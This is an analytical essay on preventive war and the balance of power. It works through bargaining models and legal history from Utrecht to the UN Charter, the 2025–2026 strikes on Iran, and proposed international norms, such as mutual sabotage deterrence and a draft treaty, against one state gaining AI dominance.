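A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to grow stronger, so figures on present strength are a poor way to study such wars. Researchers need to know what leaders expected, but leaders seldom recorded their forecasts. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used its predictions in place of the missing forecasts. They found that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war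 against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

This is better evidence on preventive war than a count of alliances, because it connects expected growth with who attacked whom. But the forecasts are the researchers' own, and the leaders may have feared something else. In 1701 ministers in London worried about a will, a sickly royal family and the order of succession to the French throne, which a forecast based on armies or revenues would not capture. The result also doesn't show whether the attackers were wise, since attacking a growing neighbour may have prevented a worse war later or started a war that would otherwise never have happened.

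### A promise the rising state cannot keep

A declining state and a rising one could avoid the destruction of war by agreeing on a division that reflected their chances of winning. James Fearon gave the standard explanation of why they might still fight in 1995, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, restates and extends it. The rising state may be unable to bind itself not to use its later strength. No court can enforce the agreement, so the declining state has to judge whether its rival will still want to keep it after growing stronger.

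Suppose two states dispute a province whose revenue is worth 1 a year. A year's delay multiplies the value of revenue by d, so with d = 0.9, next year's revenue is worth 0.9 today. Keeping the province for ever is then worth 1/(1 − d) = 10. One state is declining, so its probability of winning a war falls from p1 this year to p2 next year. The winner keeps the province permanently, and a war costs each side a one-time amount c.

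If the declining state fights now, it can expect p1/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole revenue, worth 1. From next year the rising state is stronger and, in this version, sets the terms. It will offer just enough to stop its rival from fighting, which is p2/(1 − d) − c. The declining state therefore fights now if:

p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[p2/(1 − d) − c]

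Let p1 = 0.7 and c = 1. Fighting now is worth 7 − 1 = 6. If p2 = 0.68, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (6.8 − 1) = 6.22, so the state waits. If p2 = 0.6, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (6 − 1) = 5.5, so it fights. The state fights if p2 is below about 0.656. If c = 3, it fights only if p2 is below about 0.633.

A fall from 0.7 to 0.65 lies between these two points, so it leads to war when fighting costs 1 and to peace when fighting costs 3. A norm that lowers the cost of attacking early, perhaps because other governments no longer condemn such attacks, therefore makes smaller shifts in power dangerous. If most German princes had thought that fear justified Frederick II's march into Saxony, the Empire might not have been among his enemies.

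The two switching points are close together because the cost of war lowers the declining state's payoff whether it fights now or waits. Fighting now costs it c. If it waits, the rising state can offer it less next year, because war would still cost the declining state c then. Only the difference between c and 0.9c favours waiting.

The result depends heavily on which state sets the terms. Powell's general condition allows the rising state to make the largest concession it could be trusted to honour, which would leave it no better off than if it fought next year. The declining state then gains everything that the two save by avoiding war. If the loss from fighting is 1, it attacks only if its chance of winning will drop from 0.7 to below about 0.456, and if the loss is 3, only if it will drop below about 0.033. A generous rising state can thus grow a great deal without being attacked, and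 smaller losses from fighting do far more to undermine the peace. In Powell's summary, the states fight when the shift in power within one period is larger than the total they would save by not fighting.

Vattel's p × H rule leaves out this comparison because it has no term for how much worse a state's position will be if it waits a year.

A norm could also change p1, the declining state's present chance of winning, by persuading other states to join an early attack. Suppose allies raised that chance from 0.7 to 0.8 but would not help next year. With the rising state setting the terms and a cost of 1, the declining state would fight if it expected its chance to fall below about 0.767. It would then tolerate a drop of just over three percentage points, compared with more than four without the allies. In the model, therefore, a strong state that has started to decline has more reason to attack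 than a weak one, whereas Utrecht's negotiators had worried mainly about the strongest state growing stronger.

### Slow growth, inheritances and fortresses

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. With a cost of 1 and the rising state setting the terms, a sudden fall in the declining state's power from 0.7 to 0.6 leads to war. If the same fall comes in five yearly steps of 0.02, no step is large enough to cause war, and the declining state never attacks.

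In the bargaining models, large and sudden shifts in power are dangerous. This gives some support to the distinction that eighteenth-century writers drew, on grounds of fairness, between a king who grew stronger by improving his courts and farms and one who inherited a kingdom such as Spain. An inheritance could add in a day the kind of strength that improvement took decades to build. The treaties of 1713 forbade a union of crowns, which would have been a large and sudden shift, but did not restrict slow growth. Philip V's oaths, the entry in the Parlement's register and the joint guarantee were also attempts to solve a commitment problem, since each made it harder, though not impossible, for him to go back on his word later.

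Thomas Chadefaux asks why a rising state does not agree to limit its growth in power. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the things that make them powerful, for example by demilitarising a border zone or giving up an arms programme. If war breaks out, such a bargain must have been impossible or too disadvantageous. The obstacles he lists include third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of exchanging one kind of power for another.

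Dunkirk is an example of such a bargain. After Louis XIV agreed to destroy its harbour, he began a new canal and port at nearby Mardyck. The British could see the works and protested, and in 1717 France accepted limits on them by treaty, without a war.

Vattel's demand for securities resembles that sort of bargain, but it can lead to war in a way that Fearon and Powell describe. Suppose two states are dividing land that is itself a source of military strength. Fearon found that they never fight if each small strip changes the chances of victory only slightly. One state makes a series of small demands, and the other gives way each time because resisting would be no better. Powell shows that this can break down at a mountain pass or a river, where one concession changes the military position abruptly. The state asked for the pass knows that its rival will then be able to demand much more, so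 it may prefer to fight while it still holds the pass. The same is true of a frontier fortress, so a nervous neighbour that asks for one as a security may bring on the war it says it wants to avoid.

Powell traces pre-emptive war to the same cause. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Suppose two equal states each have a 60 per cent chance of winning if they strike first and a 40 per cent chance if the other does, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. By striking first, each can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent of the prize, and no division gives both of them that much. If striking first gives only a 55 per cent chance of winning, each can expect 49.5 per cent, and an equal split satisfies both.

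Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may have to pay for a large army every year just to deter an attack. At the discount used above, an army that costs 0.2 a year costs 2 in total. If a war could remove the threat for good at an expected cost of less than 2, including the risk of defeat, the state would do better to fight. The expense of standing armies, which Vattel lamented, can therefore be a reason for war.

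### What the models leave out

In the calculations above, each state knows the other's strength and how it will behave when its power changes. Many explanations instead attribute war to uncertainty, where one side offers too little because it misjudges what the other would accept. Powell thinks such explanations are important but give an odd account of the 1930s, when better information made war more likely. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but was not sure. Britain and France went on making concessions. They fought in 1939 because Britain had become more confident that it faced a ruler it was unwilling to satisfy.

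Supporters of early action often cite these years, since Germany was much weaker in 1936 than in 1939. But Cadogan's doubt was reasonable given what he knew. A rule that let states attack whenever an official had such suspicions would also have let them attack many governments that had no further ambitions.

The formula assumes that the winner keeps the whole prize forever, which fits the eighteenth century badly. Frederick II, for instance, ended his war with the borders he had started with. If a victory only delays a rival's growth, fighting early is worth less than the formula implies. The models also usually treat a state as a single decision-maker with one budget. Powell notes that factions within a state may be unable to trust each other to share the gains of peace, which can lead to a foreign war that a united government would have avoided.

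### Deterring the build-up

The models so far leave out a government's choice whether to build a fleet or a fortress, which may depend on whether it expects to be attacked for building one. Game theorists who include this choice find that a credible threat of preventive war can prevent both the build-up and the war, if the build-up is easy to see.

In one example, two states share a yearly revenue, of which the stronger gets 0.65 and the weaker 0.35. War would cost each of them 1, and the stronger would win with probability 0.7. The weaker state considers an arms programme that costs 0.25 and would lower that probability to 0.5 by next year. If it does nothing, its share is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5. If it arms and the stronger state discovers the programme in time, the stronger state will attack, and the weaker can expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 − 0.25 = 1.75. The weaker state would therefore lose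 by arming openly, so it does not arm and there is no war.

If the programme stays secret, however, the weaker state keeps its 0.35 this year and can dictate terms worth 6 from next year. Its total before subtracting the cost is 0.35 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.75. The state will take the risk if it thinks the chance of discovery is below about 53 per cent.

The stronger state knows this, so it has to consider whether its neighbour has a secret programme. Attacking is worth 6 to it. Leaving its neighbour alone is worth 6.5 if there is no programme, but only 0.65 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.25 if there is one. It should therefore attack once it thinks the chance of a programme is above about 22 per cent. If it attacks at that threshold and its estimate is accurate, its victim will be innocent nearly four times out of five. If the cost of fighting falls from 1 to 0.75, the threshold drops to about 12 per cent.

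The same threat that discourages visible arming can thus lead to attacks on states that are not arming, and the less attackers stand to lose, the more innocent states they will attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors later found it had largely abandoned. Inspection before a war addresses the problem more directly than permission to attack does, because it lets states prove they are not arming and makes those that are easier to deter.

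Deterrence also complicates Bell and Johnson's result. If some governments gave up plans to arm because they feared an attack, their restraint would not appear in the figures as a war prevented. The data would mostly contain growth that governments could not avoid, thought they could hide, or considered worth the risk. A study of the wars that followed could then make the threat of preventive war look more harmful than it was.

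### Why the European record cannot isolate a legal norm

To measure how a norm affects early attacks, a researcher would want to compare similar groups of states, some of which accepted the norm and some of which did not. Europe between 1495 and 1945 offers no such comparison, because its great powers dealt with one another under broadly the same law at the same time. The usual list of serious bids for mastery is also short: those of the Habsburgs Charles V and Philip II, of Louis XIV, of Napoleon, and of Germany in the two world wars. These cases differ in weapons, finance, religion and forms of government as well as in law, and there are too few of them to separate the effect of law from the rest.

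Comparing the years before and after Utrecht has the same problem. General war did not return to Europe until 1740, but the settlement is not the only possible cause. Louis XIV died in 1715, his successor was a child, Britain and France were both deep in debt, and the two were allies from 1716. Any of these could explain much of the quiet.

It is also unclear what researchers should count as the norm, because governments used "balance" both for the ban of 1713 and for standards as broad as Vattel's. Counting the wars in which a government cited the balance would not help, since governments chose their public reasons to persuade, as Frederick II did in 1756.

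In the bargaining models, a norm affects the decision to go to war mainly by changing how much an attacker expects to lose and how many allies will help. Historians can sometimes observe these effects, but can rarely separate them from those of ordinary interest. The Imperial Diet's vote against Frederick penalized his attack, but it is hard to say how much of the penalty was for breaking the law and how much was for making an enemy of Austria, which was influential in the Diet.

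## How later law treated the claimed right, from 1814 to the UN Charter and today

The wars against Napoleon brought the balance of power back into treaties. In the preamble of the *Treaty of Paris* of 30 May 1814, Britain, its allies and France declared their wish for a permanent peace "founded upon a just repartition of force" between the states of Europe. In a secret article, France also agreed that a congress at Vienna would arrange a real and lasting balance on principles the allies had settled among themselves.

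As at Utrecht, specific clauses set out the duties. No prince who wore a foreign crown, or was destined to wear one, could rule Holland. Antwerp had to remain a purely commercial port, and France gave up a third of the warships in the ports it was handing back. Nothing in the treaty allowed the allies to attack France merely for recovering its strength.

At the Congress of Vienna, a statistical committee measured the disputed territories by population, although the French minister Talleyrand objected that people were not all of equal value to a state. The powers used the count to divide conquered land, but a government could not use it to judge when a neighbour had grown too strong.

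### What the textbook writers made of it

Vattel could prove a right by reasoning from natural law, but by 1900 few jurists accepted such proofs. Oppenheim (1912), in the second edition of *International Law. A Treatise*, wrote that "a Law of Nature does not exist", although he found that diplomats still treated Vattel as an authority. Anyone arguing that the balance of power was law therefore had to show that states had accepted it in treaties or by custom.

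*The Balance of Power in International Law* (Vagts and Vagts 1979) surveys how jurists related the balance of power to law. Some treated it as part of the law, and others as a condition that the law needed. Many thought it was an obstacle to a legal order based on anything better than force.

Robert Phillimore, an English judge, accepted a right to intervene against a state that was growing dangerously through acquisitions abroad. In 1900 the French writer Donnadieu argued that the balance was a legal principle. The best evidence for this view was the series of congresses, from Vienna in 1815 to Berlin in 1878, at which the great powers rearranged territory in the name of the balance.

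The American diplomat Henry Wheaton concluded the opposite from the same kind of evidence, that questions about the balance "belong rather to the science of politics than of public law". The interventions he reviewed followed no fixed principle, so nobody could derive from them a rule for the next similar case. Sir Philip Francis had made much the same objection over Ochakov. The objection is strong because a custom requires states to treat like cases alike, and the powers had intervened when it suited them.

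A writer's nationality often affected his view. The Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore complained that balance-of-power politics hurt small countries, and mentioned Italy's loss of Nice and Savoy to France. His French translator added a note saying that this complaint was ungracious from an Italian, since French intervention in 1859 had made Italian unity possible. Carlos Calvo of Argentina condemned the French intervention in Mexico, which France had partly justified by the balance of power, but thought that some interventions within Europe had done good.

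### Oppenheim's excuse without a right

Lassa Oppenheim, a German-born jurist who taught in England, first published his treatise in 1905. In it he called an equilibrium an "indispensable condition of the very existence of International Law". He argued that if states could not keep one another in check, the strongest would act as it pleased and the law would disappear. Yet in a footnote he insisted that the balance was a political principle, not a legal one.

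He reconciled these claims by distinguishing a right from an excuse. If one state has a right to interfere in another's affairs, for example under a treaty, the other has a duty to submit. A state that intervenes to preserve the balance has no such right. The law excuses its violation of the other state's independence, but that state may resist. In the invented case, the republic and its allies could force the king to give up his province, and he could lawfully fight them.

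This leaves the frightened state with nearly everything a right would have given it. Oppenheim accepted that each state had to judge for itself whether the balance was in danger, and that governments had always found it easy "to find or pretend some legal justification". He relied on the jealousy of the great powers to prevent abuse, but admitted that this restrained weak states more than strong ones.

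His claim that law needs an equilibrium is also factually doubtful. No coalition balanced the United States after the Cold War, but governments kept making treaties and mostly complied with them. A dominant state may face fewer consequences for breaking the law without destroying it for everyone else. Vagts and Vagts note that later editions of the treatise omit the remark about equilibrium.

### The *Caroline*

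Jurists developed a much narrower test for self-defence. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island on the American side of the Niagara river and used a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to bring in men and supplies. A British force crossed into American territory, seized the boat and sent it over the falls.

Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, told Britain in 1841 that it had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its men had done nothing excessive. Britain accepted the test and argued that it had met it. The king's larger army and new province would fall far short of that test.

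By this standard, Britain would have struggled to defend its seizure of the Danish fleet in 1807. Believing that France was about to seize the fleet, Britain asked Denmark to hand over the ships until the end of the war and offered protection in return. When the Danes refused, the British bombarded Copenhagen and took the ships. Oppenheim lists this with the *Caroline* as an example of self-preservation, but Britain had time to negotiate, and Denmark had done it no wrong. Vattel allowed a state to demand securities of this kind, but only from a state with a bad record, which Denmark did not have.

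Webster's test applied to a raid between two countries at peace. It did not limit a government's freedom to declare war, which most jurists of the time thought the law left unregulated. A state that feared its neighbour's growth could therefore avoid the test by starting a full war.

### The ban on war

After 1918 many people blamed the balance of power for the First World War. The Norwegian pacifist Christian Lange called it "only the logical result of the policy of equilibrium". The parties to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war as an instrument of national policy and agreed to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. A war to keep a rival from growing is an instrument of national policy, so the parties gave up any freedom to fight one.

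Self-defence remained lawful, and the American government stated during the negotiations that each nation "alone is competent to decide" when it was necessary. A government could therefore still have waged a preventive war by calling it defensive. The Nuremberg tribunal closed this gap in 1946, when it held that a court must be able to review a plea of self-defence if the law is ever to be enforced. The judges applied Webster's formula and rejected the German defendants' claim that they had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

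The United Nations Charter of 1945 goes further than the pact, because Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force as well as war. Under Article 39 the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, and it may then order sanctions or authorise force. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that a state using force in self-defence must explain itself to the Council and bears the burden of justification.

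The Charter's standard, a "threat to the peace", is as vague as Vattel's "formidable power". Its main innovation is that the fifteen-member Security Council, rather than the state that feels threatened, judges whether the standard is met. The Council can act against a threat long before an attack, which an individual state may not do. But any of the five permanent members can veto such action, and these include the states most likely to become dominant. The Charter therefore provides no collective remedy against the kind of power that worried the negotiators of Utrecht.

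Governments still disagree about whether a state may act in self-defence before an attack begins. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that some states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, while others, especially in the Global South, accept it only once the attack has begun.

### Osirak and Nicaragua

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was about to complete near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq meant to build bombs with it and that a later strike would have spread radioactive material over the city. Twelve days later, in resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and considered Iraq entitled to redress.

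The vote is strong evidence against a right of preventive attack, because the United States, Israel's closest ally, could have vetoed the resolution and did not. However, the American ambassador said that the attack broke the Charter only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which leaves open whether Israel could lawfully have attacked after exhausting them. The Council imposed no sanctions, so the breach had few consequences for Israel.

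The International Court of Justice came closest to addressing a rival's growing power in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined its harbours. It said it was defending El Salvador, and it also complained of Nicaragua's military build-up. The judges held that the only limits on a state's armaments are those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, and that this applies to all states.

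States have often accepted such limits, though seldom freely. France had to leave Dunkirk unfortified until 1783, Napoleon restricted Prussia to 42,000 soldiers, and the powers at Berlin in 1878 forbade Montenegro to have a navy. In each case the limit bound one named state and was easy to check.

The judges rejected the plea of self-defence but gave no opinion on imminent attacks, which neither side had raised. They also said that if a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, its behaviour confirms the rule. This principle is useful for reading manifestos like Frederick II's, although it cannot show that the rule restrains anybody.

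### Washington in 2002 and the panel of 2004

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's administration published a national security strategy that proposed widening the idea of an imminent threat. The administration argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction would not assemble visible armies first. It wrote that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and the stronger the case for acting early, even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. This is Vattel's reasoning that a larger possible harm strengthens the right to act, but without his requirement to ask for securities.

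The administration also promised "a balance of power that favors human freedom". It wanted American forces strong enough to discourage rivals from trying to equal them. Vattel had used the term for a Europe in which nobody could dictate to the rest, but the strongest state in the world was now using it for an arrangement that preserved its lead.

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it relied mainly on Security Council resolutions dating back to the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. Like Frederick in 1756, it had defended preventive war in general but justified the war it fought on different grounds.

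Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, asked a High-level Panel of sixteen former ministers, diplomats and other officials to study the question. In December 2004 they concluded that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If the danger is more distant, the state should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. The panel rejected a unilateral right to preventive force because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". Vattel had used a similar argument against attacking a state merely for its power.

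The Council may, however, refuse for bad reasons, or a veto may block action. The panel answered that if a threat is not imminent, there is still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. That is true of many threats, but in bargaining models of war delay is the problem, because the declining state will be weaker when it tries again. The panel in effect accepted this risk, as Grotius had, to avoid giving every state the same licence. At a summit in 2005, governments declared the Charter sufficient as it stood and did not adopt the panel's reading of self-defence.

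### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, military sites and leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 21 June. According to a chronology on the legal website Just Security, the two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, oil and gas facilities and a residential tower in neighbouring Arab states.

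The argument over Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was partly about the meaning of "imminent". Some lawyers count an attack as imminent once the victim has reached its last good chance to stop it, even if the attack is still some way off. Israel maintained that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon and that if it waited, it would be too late to act. But the last chance to stop a rival from getting a weapon may come long before anyone decides to use it. If reaching that last chance is enough to make an attack imminent, a declining state can nearly always claim to have reached it.

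The attack of February 2026 has had fewer defenders. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, both Israeli law professors, wrote on Just Security a week later that a broad consensus was forming among international lawyers that the operation went beyond Article 51, since neither attacker had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. They noted that even Michael Schmitt, an American specialist who had been open to a defence of the 2025 strikes, judged this one unlawful. In April more than a hundred experts called the attack a clear violation of the Charter, in a letter reprinted in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*.

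Israel described the strikes as "preventive". Two legal scholars replied, in an article carried by DT Next, that preventive war has no basis in international law. They also pointed out that American and Iranian negotiators had agreed to continue talks two days before the strikes.

In a memorandum of 21 April, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the American government described the operation as the latest round of an "ongoing international armed conflict". A state already at war need not wait for a new attack before each operation. The government also said that it was defending Israel, at Israel's request, as well as itself. It did not defend a right of prevention. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, had already argued in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that an American letter to the Council identified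 no legal basis for the attack.

Israel has some basis for claiming an ongoing conflict, because Iran had attacked it directly with missiles in 2024. The claim is weaker for the United States, and after eight months without major fighting it is weak for both. If old hostilities kept a conflict going indefinitely, any two states that had once fought could attack each other whenever they liked. The stated aims fit prevention better than defence, since they included destroying Iran's navy and missile factories and ensuring that it never had nuclear weapons.

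In November 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that future risks alone do not create a right of self-defence, while American officials cited the protection of their forces and of Israel, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026). Most specialists would accept Araghchi's statement of the law, though Iran's own strikes on its neighbours raise questions under the same articles. Majid Ansari, Iran's vice president for legal affairs, has said that cases are under way in the United States and four European countries, according to The Yeshiva World's *LEGAL OFFENSIVE*.

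A binding ruling on the attack itself is unlikely. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution against it, and the International Criminal Court cannot try American, Israeli or Iranian leaders for aggression because their countries have not joined the court. Most published legal opinion holds that the 2026 attack was unlawful. The American appeal to self-defence also supports the rule, by the principle of the *Nicaragua* judgment. But the rule did not prevent the attack, and governments may eventually change its meaning if they keep stretching "imminent" and "ongoing".

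### What a state may do about a growing rival

Under current law, the republic in the hypothetical case may do most of what Vattel allowed in peacetime. It may enlarge its army, find allies, invite their troops onto its territory and promise to fight if the king attacks any of them. It may also propose a treaty that limits both armies and lets inspectors count the regiments.

The republic may usually refuse to trade with him. In the *Nicaragua* case the judges did not regard the American trade embargo as unlawful intervention under general international law, but they found that it broke a treaty of friendship between the two countries. The republic therefore has to check its treaty commitments. Many trade agreements have exceptions for national security, and governments interpret these broadly.

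Under the UN Charter, a state may not attack another because its king has doubled his army or inherited a province, and it may not send agents to wreck his arsenals. Vattel would have allowed a state to demand a frontier fortress from a king with a bad record and threaten war if he refused. That threat is now unlawful, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty obtained by such a threat is void.

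If the republic thinks the king's growth endangers the peace, it can ask the Security Council to act, but this will achieve little if he or a close ally has a veto. The republic may fight once he attacks. If his army is moving to the frontier with orders to cross, many governments would accept that the republic may strike first, and others would say it still has to wait.

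## What a written norm against AI dominance would permit, and its likely effects

Several writers have proposed rules for states that fear a rival's progress in artificial intelligence, much as the republic in the invented case feared the king's growth. They worry about AI dominance, a position in which one state or firm could use its AI to impose its will on the others without effective resistance.

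Nobody knows whether such a position is possible. In the usual scenario, one state alone obtains superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task. It then finds its rivals' nuclear submarines or builds an impenetrable missile defence, and they can no longer deter it. James Fearon, who gave the standard account of the commitment problem, contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence had devised them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also calls the danger speculative, but points out that a government that believed in it might start a preventive war.

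Politicians have encouraged the belief. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in September 2026 he insisted the United States would keep leading China and everyone else. They do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. But a Chinese official who believed Trump would have to consider what would happen to the countries that lost.

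### Sabotage, a treaty or restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to turn a lead in AI into permanent supremacy, and that if every power expected this, none would make the attempt. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to strikes on their power supplies.

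In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out "intelligence recursion" as the activity to deter. In such a recursion, AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, perhaps even an act of war, and that a threat of sabotage is an effort to "maintain some balance of power". On this view, the growth of power can itself be an injury, which Vattel had denied.

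In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence with present methods, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is mainly meant to prevent human extinction, but if it kept everyone from building superintelligence, it would also keep anyone from using it to dominate others.

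The draft limits training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Parties may not exceed 10²⁴ operations, and they need approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their nominal speed would take about four years to reach the upper limit, so a cheat would need a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide. The limit is low enough to rule out a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computing.

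Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in the month it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr has since proposed nearly the opposite norm in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so no single moment would offer a chance of total control. He would therefore use the time to make society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting it.

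| | Hendrycks and Khoja | Scher and colleagues | Mazarr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bid for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion | Training above the limit, hidden chips or banned research | None, since each side promises not to strike |
| Proof | Espionage, later supported by inspections | "Credible evidence"; unauthorised work over the limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence | Better intelligence, for warning only |
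| Judge | The threatened state | The state that acts, with a US–China council reviewing afterwards | Each state, but with no licence to attack |
| Remedy | Graded sabotage, up to physical attack | Sanctions first if time allows, then sabotage, seizure or strikes | Resilience, and enough investment to keep up |
| How a suspect clears itself | Openness to inspection, and no provocative fortification | An answer within five days, and inspections | Public assurances and visible restraint |

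Fortifying an AI facility could count as evidence of guilt under MAIM and as a contribution to peace under Mazarr's plan. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. If a rival fortifies its project after repeated warnings and refuses to negotiate, they take this as confirmation that it is belligerent. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI facilities. He argues that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, and that MAIM instead makes the first strike routine.

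Both positions have some support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to a race, but warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes. A norm therefore has to specify what protection it allows. Otherwise, if a government moves a data centre underground to keep out spies, its rival may take the move as proof of a bid for dominance.

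### What the law already allows

Under the UN Charter, a state may not bomb a rival's data centres merely because they are more advanced than its own. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack on the United States, or the imminent threat of one, that would justify self-defence.

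Quieter sabotage may be lawful. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, in which an intruder corrupts the examples a model learns from, is unlikely to count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention if the intruder meant to dictate the other state's decisions, but they find no rule that forbids cyber sabotage in itself. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, complains more broadly that the law on force covers the start and conduct of wars but neglects military preparations in peacetime.

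The proposals would change this law in opposite directions. Mazarr's promise would forbid quiet sabotage as well as bombing. Article XII of the institute's draft would authorise both as "Protective Actions" against a state that is building superintelligence or is about to. The draft bases this on the Charter's right of self-defence and argues that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

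Governments that signed might be able to consent to such measures in advance, though lawyers disagree about how far a state can do that. The draft also covers states that never signed, but this clause would not make it lawful to bomb them, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. Under the draft, a state must remove or disable its larger chip clusters before it withdraws, and it can still become a target afterwards.

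Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Both wrote in 2025, before Iran retaliated for the attack of February 2026. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

### What a norm could add

With a written norm, governments would know in advance what they had promised to resist. If the norm limited training runs, officials in Tokyo, Berlin and Brasília could read the same inspection report and ask whether it showed a breach before deciding whose side to take. That would spare a coalition much of the kind of argument that Pitt lost over Ochakov.

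A coalition enforcing the norm would still need the strength to act. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Delaney put the United States and China only months apart in AI development. To enforce the norm, other states would therefore need help from the two countries most able to break it. Scher and colleagues accept this and build their coalition around those two. It could restrain a third country, but could restrain the United States or China only if the other was willing to act.

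A norm could also entitle states to ask one another for assurances. Hendrycks and Khoja have little faith in these, writing that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. This is the commitment problem again, and Patell and Guest think powerful AI makes it worse. The gains from breaking the promise could far outweigh the damage to a government's reputation. A sincere government may change its mind once it has nobody to fear, or lose office to people who never intended to keep the promise. Voters may also not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary if their country gained by it.

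Patell and Guest add, however, that a rival does not have to be certain it is safe. To fear for its independence, it must believe that AI dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that the United States would use it to destroy that independence. Suppose the rival gives the first a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance if the ones before it are true. It then puts the danger at 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If assurances lower the last figure to 30 per cent, the danger falls to 7.5 per cent, and a rival that would attack only above 10 per cent would not attack.

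The assurances they discuss include rules about respecting other countries' sovereignty, written into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour. They also look for guarantees that would make it hard or impossible for a country to crush a rival, not just penalize it for doing so. Some of the more effective assurances depend on technology that does not exist yet.

The best argument for a norm with a definite limit is probably that it protects lawful growth. Under the institute's draft, a country may use existing AI to improve its hospitals, tax collection and factories, and may train small models without asking anyone. It breaks no rule by growing rich. Justi's complaint that the balance of power punishes good government would have little force against such a treaty, but more against MAIM, because a state might reach the forbidden position first simply by having the best researchers.

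### How a norm could lead to attacks

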